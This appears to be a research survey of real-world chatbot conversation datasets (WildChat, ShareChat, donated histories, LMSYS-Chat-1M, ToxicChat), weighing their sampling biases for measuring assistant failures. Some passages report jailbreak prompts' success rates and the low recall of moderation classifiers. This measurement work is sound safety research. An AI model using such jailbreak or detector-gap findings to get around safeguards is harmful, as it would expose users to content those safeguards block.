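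Programming and creative writing make up a larger share of conversations among WildChat's least active users than among Copilot's most active users. Programming accounts for 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's least active users, compared with 8.9% among Copilot's most active and 5.1% among its least active. For creative writing, the figures are 21.6%, 6.4% and 3.5%. Everyday subjects are less common in WildChat. Among the least active users of each, home and car questions make up 4.9% of conversations in Copilot and 1.2% in WildChat, and travel makes up 3.2% and 0.6%.

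The resemblance to heavy users holds even though *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that nearly 95% of the addresses in the full version have only one conversation. Someone who finds a free GPT-4 page on Hugging Face has probably used chatbots before, and may behave like a regular user on the first visit. The resemblance doesn't come from a few extreme cases, because Hicke and Tomlinson had already removed the busiest addresses and those that seemed to be shared networks. These 3,099 addresses were under 0.2% of the total but held 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public version.

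Individual Copilot users changed very little. Compared with the changes within individuals, changes across Copilot as a whole were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Copilot's traffic changed mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users, so following the same volunteers for another year would not keep a sample of transcripts up to date.

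### How far to trust the comparison

Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that addresses are a poor substitute for accounts, and that mixing up people could by itself blur the differences between light and heavy users within WildChat. The overall shares in the table are unaffected because they don't depend on identifying anyone.

The labels for task completion are weak. Two people checked 300 WildChat conversations and agreed with each other on 62% of them. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. Hicke and Tomlinson had deliberately included many conversations that the model marked as incomplete, and after correcting for this they estimate agreement of 72% and 81% across the whole dataset. Many disagreements were about conversations with no real task, such as one where the user only typed "Hi", so they treat completion as a rough sign of whether the user had a definite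 task. The comparison with heavy users relies on the labels for purpose and subject, which are probably better, since earlier work with similar instructions and GPT-4 found moderate to high agreement with people.

The bigger difficulty is that Copilot's traffic also reflects one particular product. Copilot was attached to a search engine, and the sample is from 2024 and covers only the English-language interface, whereas WildChat has dozens of languages. People who reach a chatbot through Bing presumably look up more facts than people who open ChatGPT. The study shows convincingly that WildChat's users don't resemble Copilot's typical users, but the gap between WildChat and ChatGPT could well be smaller, at least for lookups.

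### Programs posing as visitors

Hicke and Tomlinson dropped WildChat's later months because of automated traffic, which comes in huge spikes from September 2024 onwards. They called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. By this definition, 774 templates account for 39% of the public version.

The ten most common templates include instructions for checking job advertisements, translating recipes into French, writing Russian film descriptions and producing training data for other models. These appear to come from software using the free page instead of OpenAI's paid interface. Removing the templated conversations shrinks the spikes by more than half but still leaves an implausible number of apparent users, so the definition probably misses many templated conversations.

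Templates make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Each template has about 1,600 conversations on average. If outcomes within a template correlate at 0.1, the 1.25 million templated conversations are equivalent to fewer than 8,000 independent ones under the formula for clustered data given earlier.

Popular prompt templates can also create false trends. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof drew 1,000 English transcripts from each month and rated how skilfully people used the chatbot. One template, a viral recipe for writing image prompts, made up 16% of their sample. With it included, moderately skilled users seemed to become less common over time, but only because the template had gone out of fashion. The decline disappeared without the template. Potts and Sudhof left it out of most of their analysis but say that no single choice is right, because real services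 get such traffic too.

### What researchers leave out

Every study of WildChat discards some of the data first, and the discarded part is seldom random. This matters for Potts and Sudhof's earlier paper, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, because its headline numbers are easy to quote as general failure rates. Potts and Sudhof started with 478,498 English transcripts from the first release. They excluded conversations that were adversarial or explicit, that they couldn't classify, or in which the model refused immediately, and then sampled 100,000 of the rest.

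Language models labelled 63% of these conversations as failures of some kind. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. The most common patterns were users leaving abruptly, answers that missed what the user wanted and wrong answers given with complete confidence.

These findings concern the quality of help given to cooperative users. Immediate refusals were mostly responses to invalid input, but a safety researcher would want to keep the others, because a refusal can be a working safeguard or a failure to help someone with a reasonable question. Nobody applied the same labels to the excluded conversations, so excluding them could have raised or lowered the 63% figure.

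Potts and Sudhof also checked whether their findings hold for newer models. They had four, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write fresh replies to 2,000 conversations that had a single user message. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to less than 10%. But the original models had failed in 63% of the full sample, and the rate was probably lower here partly because longer conversations were left out. The newer models weren't tested on those conversations, which give an assistant more chances to lose track or contradict itself. Opus 4.6 also judged all the replies, including its own.

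Other studies narrow the data in ways that suit their questions:

- Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, wanted to see how habits form, so they kept only users with more than three sessions. This left 7,955 users, equivalent to about 4% of the addresses in the first release.
- *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts from the non-toxic version and drops templates, non-English chats and conversations with only one user message. It also removes every conversation that mentions any of four characters from a video game, to get rid of one prolific user.
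- *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed duplicates and everything already in the first release, which left 1,016,665 English conversations. A filter for repeated openings then cut these to 247,830.
- *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) keeps only American users of WildChat but applies no such limit to the shared conversations it compares them with, and acknowledges that the contrast therefore mixes geography with the way each set was collected.

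Several of these choices favour committed users by requiring multiple sessions or messages, and WildChat already has too many people who behave like them. Someone who asks one frightened question and never returns would not appear in either Zhu and colleagues' sample or the user-simulator study. Anyone who reuses a filtered set should count what each step removed and, if possible, measure the failure rate in the removed part.

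### What WildChat has that other sources lack

Despite these faults, WildChat has the full text of every exchange it includes, with dates and rough locations. A researcher who doubts a published failure rate can read the conversations and relabel them, which an aggregate company report doesn't allow.

English accounts for 53% of WildChat's turns, compared with 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92% in ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people chose to share. Chinese and Russian each make up more than a tenth. Zhao and colleagues count 68 languages, but the rarest appear in little more than 100 messages, too few to estimate how often a model fails in them.

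Users' consent is another advantage, though nobody knows how many of them read the agreement. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that the automatic removal of personal details missed some, which stayed in the dataset until later researchers reported them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* sensibly publishes only labels and identifiers, so other researchers have to get the text from the official dataset. If a user withdraws a conversation there, its text is no longer available through either source.

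WildChat's most valuable content for safety work is the material that other sources remove or never attract. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in the first release, about twice its rate for a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and nearly forty times its rate for ShareGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content.

WildChat also records real attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Many users pasted in prompts that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues tracked the seven most common and found that 16% to 71% of uses, depending on the prompt, produced a reply that a classifier flagged as toxic. These rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, and a flagged reply is often just a sexual story. The counts also reflect repeated use more than wide use, since the most common prompt appeared 3,903 times but came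 from only 211 IP addresses. The data show which methods ordinary people adopted and how well they worked, but not how common such attempts were on ChatGPT itself, where users risked losing their accounts.

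## Conversations that users publish or donate

WildChat's users agreed to publication before they typed anything. Researchers can also collect conversations that people had for their own purposes and released afterwards, either by turning a single conversation into a public web page (link sharing) or by handing over a whole chat history (data donation). People who share links choose which conversations others will see, whereas donors mostly choose only whether to take part.

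### How the two methods select conversations

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users like Ana and 1,000 like Ben, each with 100 conversations. Ana discusses her panic attacks in 10 of hers, and Ben only asks about programming. Panic attacks therefore come up in 5% of real conversations.

Users like Ben publish links to 3% of their conversations. Users like Ana publish 1% of their ordinary conversations but only 0.1% of those about panic attacks. When researchers ask for whole histories instead, 30% of users like Ben agree, compared with 10% of users like Ana. Both methods overrepresent users like Ben about threefold relative to users like Ana. Researchers who know this can reweight the sample by counting each conversation from a user like Ana three times.

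| Share of the sample about panic attacks (true share 5%) | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Donated histories | 2.5% | 5% |
| Donated histories, if Anas first delete half of these chats | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Reweighting corrects the donated sample because the users like Ana who agreed to donate handed over their panic conversations along with everything else. The estimate from shared links stays ten times too low because users like Ana held those conversations back. Donors who delete chats before exporting introduce some of the same bias. As with any reweighting, the correction works only if the users like Ana who donate resemble those who refuse.

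### Shared links: ShareGPT and ShareChat

ShareGPT, the early collection of this kind, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users of a Chrome extension chose to publish. The version that researchers commonly use has 94,145 conversations, and it has remained in use long after the models that produced its responses became obsolete. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) used 1,193 conversations from ShareGPT and WildChat to develop a classification of what people ask AI systems to do. They planned to stop when further conversations yielded nothing new, but the classification could still be missing kinds of request that people neither publish nor type into a monitored chatbot.

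ChatGPT and its competitors now have their own share buttons. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for addresses in the format these buttons create. They opened each page with an automated browser and saved 142,808 conversations from five services.

| Service | Conversations | Share of total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 71.9% | May 2023 to August 2025 |
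| Perplexity | 17,305 | 12.1% | April 2023 to October 2025 |
| Grok | 14,415 | 10.1% | December 2024 to October 2025 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 5.2% | April 2024 to September 2025 |
| Claude | 946 | 0.7% | not recorded |

Yan and colleagues say that these shares partly reflect people's sharing habits and partly how the sample was collected, and that they cannot separate the two effects. The shares therefore don't measure the services' popularity. The sample includes only links that reached the archive, so a link sent privately to a colleague is probably absent.

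People who decide to share a conversation after having it can't have changed what they typed because researchers were watching. But the sample is self-selected, and Yan and colleagues expect users to publish conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. The WildChat figure comes from that dataset's 2024 paper, so changes to the classifier could explain part of the gap.

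It is less clear whether shared conversations make assistants look better or worse, because people publish both impressive answers and ridiculous ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that ShareChat users questioned or disputed 30.3% of the answers they could have checked, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. ShareChat conversations in which the user replied at least once were also about twice as long as those in WildChat, at 6.9 exchanges compared with 3.3. Perhaps people like to publish arguments in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake, but the differences could also arise because the two collections cover different products and countries.

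Rankings of the services are similarly hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each user request was fully met. Claude came first at 88%, followed by ChatGPT at 83% and Gemini at 77%, with Perplexity last at 67%. But 63% of requests to Perplexity sought information, Claude's figure rests on fewer than a thousand chats, and users of each service may have different reasons for sharing. The data therefore can't show which assistant would do best with the same users.

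### Whole histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) is the largest donation study discussed here and covers countries that earlier ones left out. It analyses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 active ChatGPT users, recruited between December 2025 and February 2026 through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks. Participants downloaded their histories, which went back as far as December 2022, with ChatGPT's export feature and received a fixed payment at or above the local minimum wage for the time involved.

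Before the upload, a script in the participant's browser removed names, email addresses and the account profile. No script can reliably remove every identifying detail, such as the story of a divorce or a description of a workplace.

| | Donors | Conversations | Men | Median age | Personal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 88,958 | 77.2% | 25 | 61.5% |
| Nigeria | 243 | 44,114 | 53.1% | 30 | 55.0% |
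| Brazil | 246 | 40,067 | 44.7% | 32 | 63.7% |
| Pakistan | 206 | 29,451 | 75.7% | 24 | 55.4% |

The last column gives the share of conversations that a language model classified as neither work nor coursework. Its labels matched a human reader's on 88% of 194 conversations. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth of the total. In India, work made up 18.5%, compared with the 27% OpenAI reports worldwide.

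Roy Chowdhury and Garimella caution that their donors are digitally literate people who do paid online tasks, and that many are students and few have salaried office jobs. A sample of office workers would contain more conversations about work, and about different kinds of work. Most use was personal in every age group, so the predominance of personal use doesn't depend only on the many young donors in India and Pakistan.

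OpenAI's 24 topic categories hide some uses of AI assistants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first sorted the conversations into these categories, then grouped similar conversations within each country without fixed categories, which produced between 36 and 53 topics per country. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs made up 7.0% in Nigeria, and self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan, and earning money online was among the top five topics in India and Pakistan.

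OpenAI's category of practical guidance can include questions about both symptoms and religious practice. A failure rate for the whole category could therefore hide the fact that an assistant handles one topic well and the other badly. The differences between countries may partly reflect who donated, since the Brazilian donors were older and more often women. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say they can't tell from their samples.

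They also classified conversations by whether the user was mainly asking for information, delegating a task or expressing something, such as a feeling or a reflection. The share of expressive conversations grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country.

That level is too high. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human reader called expressive, but only 35% of those it labelled expressive really were. If these rates hold throughout, a measured share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9%.

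The increase itself is better supported. Among 449 long-term users, the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, and it rose for 81% of them. People who started in different years also changed in parallel, so the arrival of new users can't explain the trend. Users may have learned that personal details bring better answers, or newer models may have led them to share more. Hicke and Tomlinson found little change in individual Copilot users, but they followed people for at most six months, whereas the typical gap here between a user's first and last months was 20 months.

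One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations per country and found that nearly all included a request. One user listed symptoms and asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A Nigerian user asked what to do about an online seller who had stopped replying after being paid. A test that checks emotional support and factual advice separately would miss such cases. Many English-only tests would also miss them, because 31% of expressive conversations in India were in other languages, compared with 11% of conversations there that delegated a task.

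### Donors in Europe and the United States

The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid research. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. They requested their data under the European right of access and received $5 for their conversations, plus up to $7 for a survey and other files. Men made up 61%, and only four donors were 65 or older.

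Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These requirements suit a study of how habits develop, but they exclude light users. The Clickworker donors had a median of 60 conversations, so more than half of them would have fallen short of the 100-conversation minimum.

The donors also differed from the heaviest users of WildChat. Only 837 WildChat addresses met the same two conditions. The researchers drew 300 of them at random and found that they had about as many conversations as the donors, but averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 for the donors. A donor's history typically spanned about two years, compared with less than one for the WildChat sample. If an assistant tends to go wrong late in a conversation, even the heaviest WildChat users' conversations are less likely to be long enough to show it.

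Health was the donors' most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, and mental health made up another 5.7%. Ceraolo and colleagues had found that only 2.7% of questions from ShareGPT and WildChat were about health and medicine. The categories and time periods differ, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that early public chats understate how often people ask about their health.

In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) rewarded people who uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude history with a playful report on their year, modelled on Spotify's annual summaries, rather than money. The team advertised on social media and received 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults, 72% of them under 35 and 67% with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants could delete anything before the analysis.

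In the study, a model flagged 73% of participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional or working lives. This is not a usable estimate of how common the problem is, because the instructions required the model to find exactly three "red flags" for each person and to be "slightly ruthless". They also told it to avoid highlighting very shameful experiences, which may have hidden some of the most serious cases.

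The age groups in all three studies start at 18, so none can show how assistants treat children.

### Who refuses

None of these three studies reports how many people declined. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied a similar group of 2,884 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had held an account for at least a month. Of these, 767 (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. That is close to the rate for other kinds of data, which typically doesn't exceed 25% when researchers ask for a donation at the end of a survey, according to Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) in *Can't get enough data?*.

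Many people are willing to donate their data but don't manage to. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users for their data. About 80% were willing, but only around a third of them succeeded in donating it. People who trusted the researchers were more willing and succeeded more often. Fang and colleagues describe exporting chatbot data as anything from cumbersome to impossible, so donated conversations probably over-represent people who are comfortable with computers, as well as people who don't mind others reading what they wrote.

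With a participation rate of 27%, estimates from donated conversations can be far off, and they can be too low by a larger factor than they can be too high. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of donors' conversations, and donors and non-donors chat equally often. If it never fails with non-donors, the true rate is 0.27%, so the estimate can be at most 3.8 times too high. If it fails three times as often with non-donors as with donors, the true rate is about 2.5%, and the donated data can't rule out a much larger difference between the two groups.

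Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 people who had donated chat histories for their records of work on Prolific, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed and those who didn't had used ChatGPT almost equally often, and the demographic differences were small. This suggests that the second request introduced little bias, but it is little evidence about the 2,117 people who never donated a chat history, because the comparison included only donors.

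*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI and offered them $20 for their chat histories, which 237 (21%) provided. Donors had to install a browser extension and download files, which probably favoured people with good computer skills. The researchers could correct statistically for who chose to donate because they also had survey answers from non-donors, which a study that recruits only donors lacks.

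Asking people whether they would donate is a poor way to predict who will. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* compared answers to hypothetical questions about sharing social media data with responses to a real request nine months later, and the correlation was only 0.28. Attitudes were more closely linked to stated willingness, and demographic characteristics to actual sharing. This is mildly encouraging for reweighting, because researchers can usually find out the age and sex of the target population but not its attitudes.

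### What donors hold back

No one seems to have directly measured which chats people delete before donating. Fang and colleagues found that participants worried about being judged even though software removed personal details and nobody kept the text. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) supports the idea that such worries depend on the subject. In an experiment with 300 users, the type of task affected whether people intended to hide their chatbot use, mainly because it changed how they expected others to judge them.

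*Donate or Create?* (2025) measured refusals by topic, though for social media posts. People asked to donate a post about a joyful event were more likely to finish than people asked for posts about other emotions. In a separate group asked to invent posts, the emotion made no difference to completion rates. Those who declined to donate cited both privacy and a lack of suitable posts. The result may not apply to chatbot conversations, since many people who wouldn't post publicly about shame or grief might discuss them with a chatbot.

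Donors do share painful material. The Character.AI users chose which chats to donate and still included some about suicidal thoughts, which made up 18% of the conversations with the most personal disclosure. Requests that could get a donor into trouble are probably less common. A student who used ChatGPT to cheat has a reason to delete the chat, and someone who used it to plan a fraud has a good reason not to donate at all, especially through a site that has their payment details.

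To learn more about deletions with little loss of privacy, researchers could have a donation tool count the conversations that each participant removes, and perhaps record their broad topics, without keeping any of the text.

### What a complete history makes possible

Donation links years of a person's conversations to facts they supply, such as age, gender and country. A shared link usually has no identifiable author, and WildChat identifies users only by IP address. Donors can also answer questionnaires, which *The Rise of AI Companions* used to connect what people discussed with their well-being. It found lower well-being among those whose chats were more often about companionship, but does not establish which caused the other.

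Sehgal and colleagues linked donated histories to records of 712,930 tasks on Prolific to see how often workers got help from ChatGPT. In a separate survey, 11% of workers admitted ever having used AI for a Prolific study. The histories showed that 68% of donors who used ChatGPT weekly had done so. Even if everyone who admitted it in the survey used ChatGPT weekly, they would make up only about 18% of the survey's weekly users, so questionnaires alone would have badly understated the behaviour.

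However, a donated history covers only one service. Three-quarters of these donors used another chatbot more than once a month, and their ChatGPT exports will omit any embarrassing questions they asked there. Temporary Chats are probably missing too, since ChatGPT doesn't keep them in the user's history.

The samples are also small when we count people instead of conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 21 demographic differences that looked reliable on their own, but only four remained so after a correction for the number of comparisons. Small samples reveal even less about rare harms. If none of 1,252 randomly chosen users had suffered some harm, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about one user in 417. Among the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025, up to 1.7 million could still have been affected.

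Other researchers usually can't read the donated conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella publish their labels with each donor's age, gender and country, but academics must apply for access to part of the text. The *Bowling with ChatGPT* data will be deleted within three years of the study's end, and Fang and colleagues kept only their analysis. But anyone can download ShareChat to check a disputed label or see how a newer model would answer the same message.

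## Public arenas where visitors compare models

People who share or donate their chats were using an assistant for their own purposes, but visitors to an arena, or model-comparison site, also help to rank the assistants. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for neither. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. Academics launched the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, in 2023, and a company now runs it under the name Arena.

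Because the pairing is anonymous, visitors don't know which models will answer, and every model gets roughly the same mix of prompts, so a comparison can be fair for arena visitors even if it doesn't hold for anyone else. But the votes measure what people like, which can conflict with safety. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how users react to refusals, cites Pasch's finding from about 50,000 arena votes that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

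### Who visits and what they ask

LMArena (2025), which operates the site, says its community wants "to explore and test the frontier of AI". In 2023 the site was free and required no registration, so visitors couldn't expect a model to remember them and had little reason to bring it a long-running problem. As with WildChat, free access may also have drawn people who wanted ordinary help without paying for it.

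Visitors' testing of the models is easiest to see in repeated prompts. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts were unlike any from earlier days. Most of the repeats were greetings, popular trick questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry", or the same visitor trying one prompt on several pairs of models. The strawberry question surged in August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, so the mix of prompts depends partly on when companies release models.

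In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-message conversations that the arena had sent to models from Cohere, where several of the researchers work. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of 20% of the prompts, and 7.3% of December 2024's prompts reappeared word for word in January. They also say that visitors are disproportionately developers. An earlier release of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. In a published reply, Arena disputes several of their claims about rankings but none of these findings.

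Visitors' languages are better documented than their countries or jobs. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of the data was in English, according to LMArena (2025).

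ChatGPT's users may be similar in this respect, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that over half of them mainly use a language other than English. But the leading other languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, so an arena sample could have about the right share of English and still have the wrong mix of other languages. One remedy is to recruit different visitors. In October 2024, the French government opened an arena for a mainly French-speaking audience, which had collected over 600,000 prompts by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

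*$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, from the investment research firm Sacra, puts LMArena's 2025 audience at over 5 million monthly users across 150 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many come from each country. LMArena has added occupational categories, but a prompt about medicine can come from a doctor, a patient or someone testing a model.

The difference matters because professionals ask harder questions. Scale Labs, which runs another comparison service, rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts about their own fields as highly difficult. A sample of mostly developers probably contains too few of these prompts.

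### LMSYS-Chat-1M

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Much of this isn't arena data in the strict sense, because the release also includes conversations in which visitors chatted with a single model or chose two to compare. Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default, accounts for about half of the conversations, and GPT-4 accounts for only 7,304.

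Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. When they sorted 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics, coding and software dominated. Two topics contained many copies of the same template, which scripts may have submitted in batches.

OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or just over 5%. It flagged 33,968 for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm. A conversation can belong to several categories. These rates varied greatly between models, as the table shows. The table's last column comes from a separate test in which Zheng and colleagues gave several models the same 50 jailbreaks, or attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

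| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply | Flagged replies to the same 50 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% | 66% (later version) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 74% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% | not tested |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 34% |
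| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 18% |

In the logs, GPT-4 gave flagged replies slightly more often than GPT-3.5, but visitors also sent it flagged messages about twice as often. The two models did equally well when tested on the same 50 jailbreak prompts. That is too few to separate models with similar scores, but using the same prompts for both removes the effect of differences between their visitors.

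Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, found a similar pattern in the 777,453 English conversations. The share in which the classifier flagged a user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Most of the variation appeared in the first message, before the model had replied. With duplicate openings removed, the rate for first messages was 15 times as high for the most-targeted model as for the least-targeted one. For later messages, it was about 7 times as high.

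Visitors may have picked models they expected to comply, or adapted their prompts to the model they were using. Zeng and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the release mixes anonymous comparisons, which allow models to be compared fairly, with chats where the visitor chose the model, and doesn't record which is which.

### ToxicChat and what the detectors missed

The 5% figure also depends on how much the classifier catches. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested existing toxicity detectors on 10,166 prompts that visitors sent to the Vicuna demo in March and April 2023. To save work, they assumed that prompts with a very low score from one detector were harmless, and labelled the rest by hand. They judged 7.1% of all prompts to be toxic and 1.75% to be jailbreaks.

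When OpenAI's classifier flagged a prompt, it was right 84.3% of the time, but it caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts. Google's Perspective caught 2.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to differences between social media, the source of most earlier toxicity data, and chatbots, where a toxic request can look like a friendly question.

These figures show how far a flagged rate can fall below the true one. Correctly flagged prompts made up 84.3% of flagged prompts but 11.7% of toxic ones, so there were about seven times as many toxic prompts as flagged ones. The same factor needn't apply to LMSYS-Chat-1M, since Zheng and colleagues counted whole conversations and OpenAI updated its classifier in August 2023. But Zheng and colleagues also expected more harmful content than was flagged.

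Detectors trained on chatbot prompts did better. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on half of their data, and it caught 68.7% of the human-labelled toxic prompts in the other half. The same model trained on six older datasets combined caught 37.2%.

Zheng and colleagues then trained a version of Vicuna to explain why a message was harmful. They tested it on 110 difficult messages, most of which were toxic and had been missed by an earlier OpenAI classifier. It scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for OpenAI's updated classifier. The choice of messages put OpenAI's classifier at a disadvantage, so these scores don't show how well that classifier would do on ordinary traffic.

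A message can be correctly flagged for harassment even when the user isn't attacking the assistant. In more recent work on the LMSYS data, Zeng and colleagues examined 223 user messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but their own list of hostile phrases had not. Only 8.1% attacked the assistant. Most of the others asked it to produce something toxic, often through a template that told it to speak as a member of some group. The harassment figure is therefore not a reliable count of angry users.

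Repetition inflates the counts as well. Zeng and colleagues' list matched jailbreak phrases in 6,403 messages, but these contained only 2,199 different texts.

### The missing fields and the refusal study

LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't include dates, user identifiers or sampling settings, which control how random a model's replies are. Visitors could change these settings with sliders. WildChat includes all three kinds of data, if scrambled IP addresses count as user identifiers.

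Kireyev explains that without dates, researchers can't check whether a result comes from a change in the traffic over time. Without the settings, they can't tell whether people who adjusted the sliders also behaved differently in other ways. Without user identifiers, they can't account for one person contributing many conversations. They can't tell, for instance, whether Vicuna-33B's many sexual conversations came from thousands of visitors or a handful.

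Kireyev used both datasets to estimate how often a refusal makes people give up. Refusals make up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, according to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). Models mostly refuse risky prompts, and people who send those are less likely to continue whatever the reply, so simply comparing people who were refused with people who weren't would be misleading.

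Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's wording and its moderation score. For the open model Koala-13B, the gap was 21 percentage points before adjustment and 3 points after, no longer distinguishable from zero.

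Thirteen estimates of how refusals affect the chance of another message were precise enough to use, each for one model in one set of conversations. Refusals clearly reduced that chance in about half of the estimates from each source (two of four from LMSYS-Chat-1M and five of nine from WildChat). The reductions ranged from 3 to 17 percentage points.

No model has a precise estimate in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, so it is unknown whether the result holds for the same model in both. GPT-4 comes closest, with an estimated loss of 16.3 points in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 17.4 points for its March 2023 version in WildChat, but the LMSYS-Chat-1M estimate is based on too few refusals to confirm the WildChat one.

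The effect also varied with the traffic. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in a general sample of WildChat and 2.9 points in a sample that deliberately included more risky prompts.

One WildChat result shows why user identifiers matter. After a refusal by GPT-3.5, users seemed 8.2 percentage points more likely to send another message. This increase would have been statistically significant if every conversation had been independent. But grouping the conversations by user multiplied the margin of error by 6.55, so the 29,936 conversations carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. The apparent increase came largely from people who kept resubmitting refused requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Kireyev could group only near-identical prompts, so a similar false result might go unnoticed there.

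Kireyev warns against applying the estimates to consumer products because users of both sites "skew toward enthusiasts and testers". For the same reason, agreement between the two sources is weak evidence about other users. For example, someone who tests chatbots for fun may not mind a refusal that would make a frightened person close the page.

### Risks that arenas exaggerate or miss

People probably test a model's limits much more often in arenas than in production traffic. In the English LMSYS conversations, Zeng and colleagues' list matched jailbreaks and other pressure on the model in 1.14% of first messages but 0.53% of second messages, which suggests that people arrive with a prompt prepared.

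Sexual role-play is probably overrepresented too. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.4% of all LMSYS conversations as sexual, whereas the Microsoft comparison described earlier classed 0.6% of conversations with Copilot's occasional users as adult. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough. The classifier flagged users more often in WildChat than in LMSYS. However, figures cited by Yan and colleagues show that it flagged the LMSYS models' replies more often than their users' messages (4.12% and 3.08%), while in WildChat it flagged users' messages more often than replies. A likely reason is that Vicuna had no safety training, in which case the LMSYS failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's commercial assistants fail.

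The 2025 preference release has newer models but a narrower range of conversations. LMArena published 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 53 models. Each row records a vote, so the data excludes conversations where the user didn't vote, such as when someone asks about suicide, reads the two replies and leaves without voting.

Arena data also lacks long relationships in which someone comes to depend on one assistant. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, but two newly drawn models then take over, with the winning reply in their context. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and even the longest session, with 118 votes, involves a series of different models.

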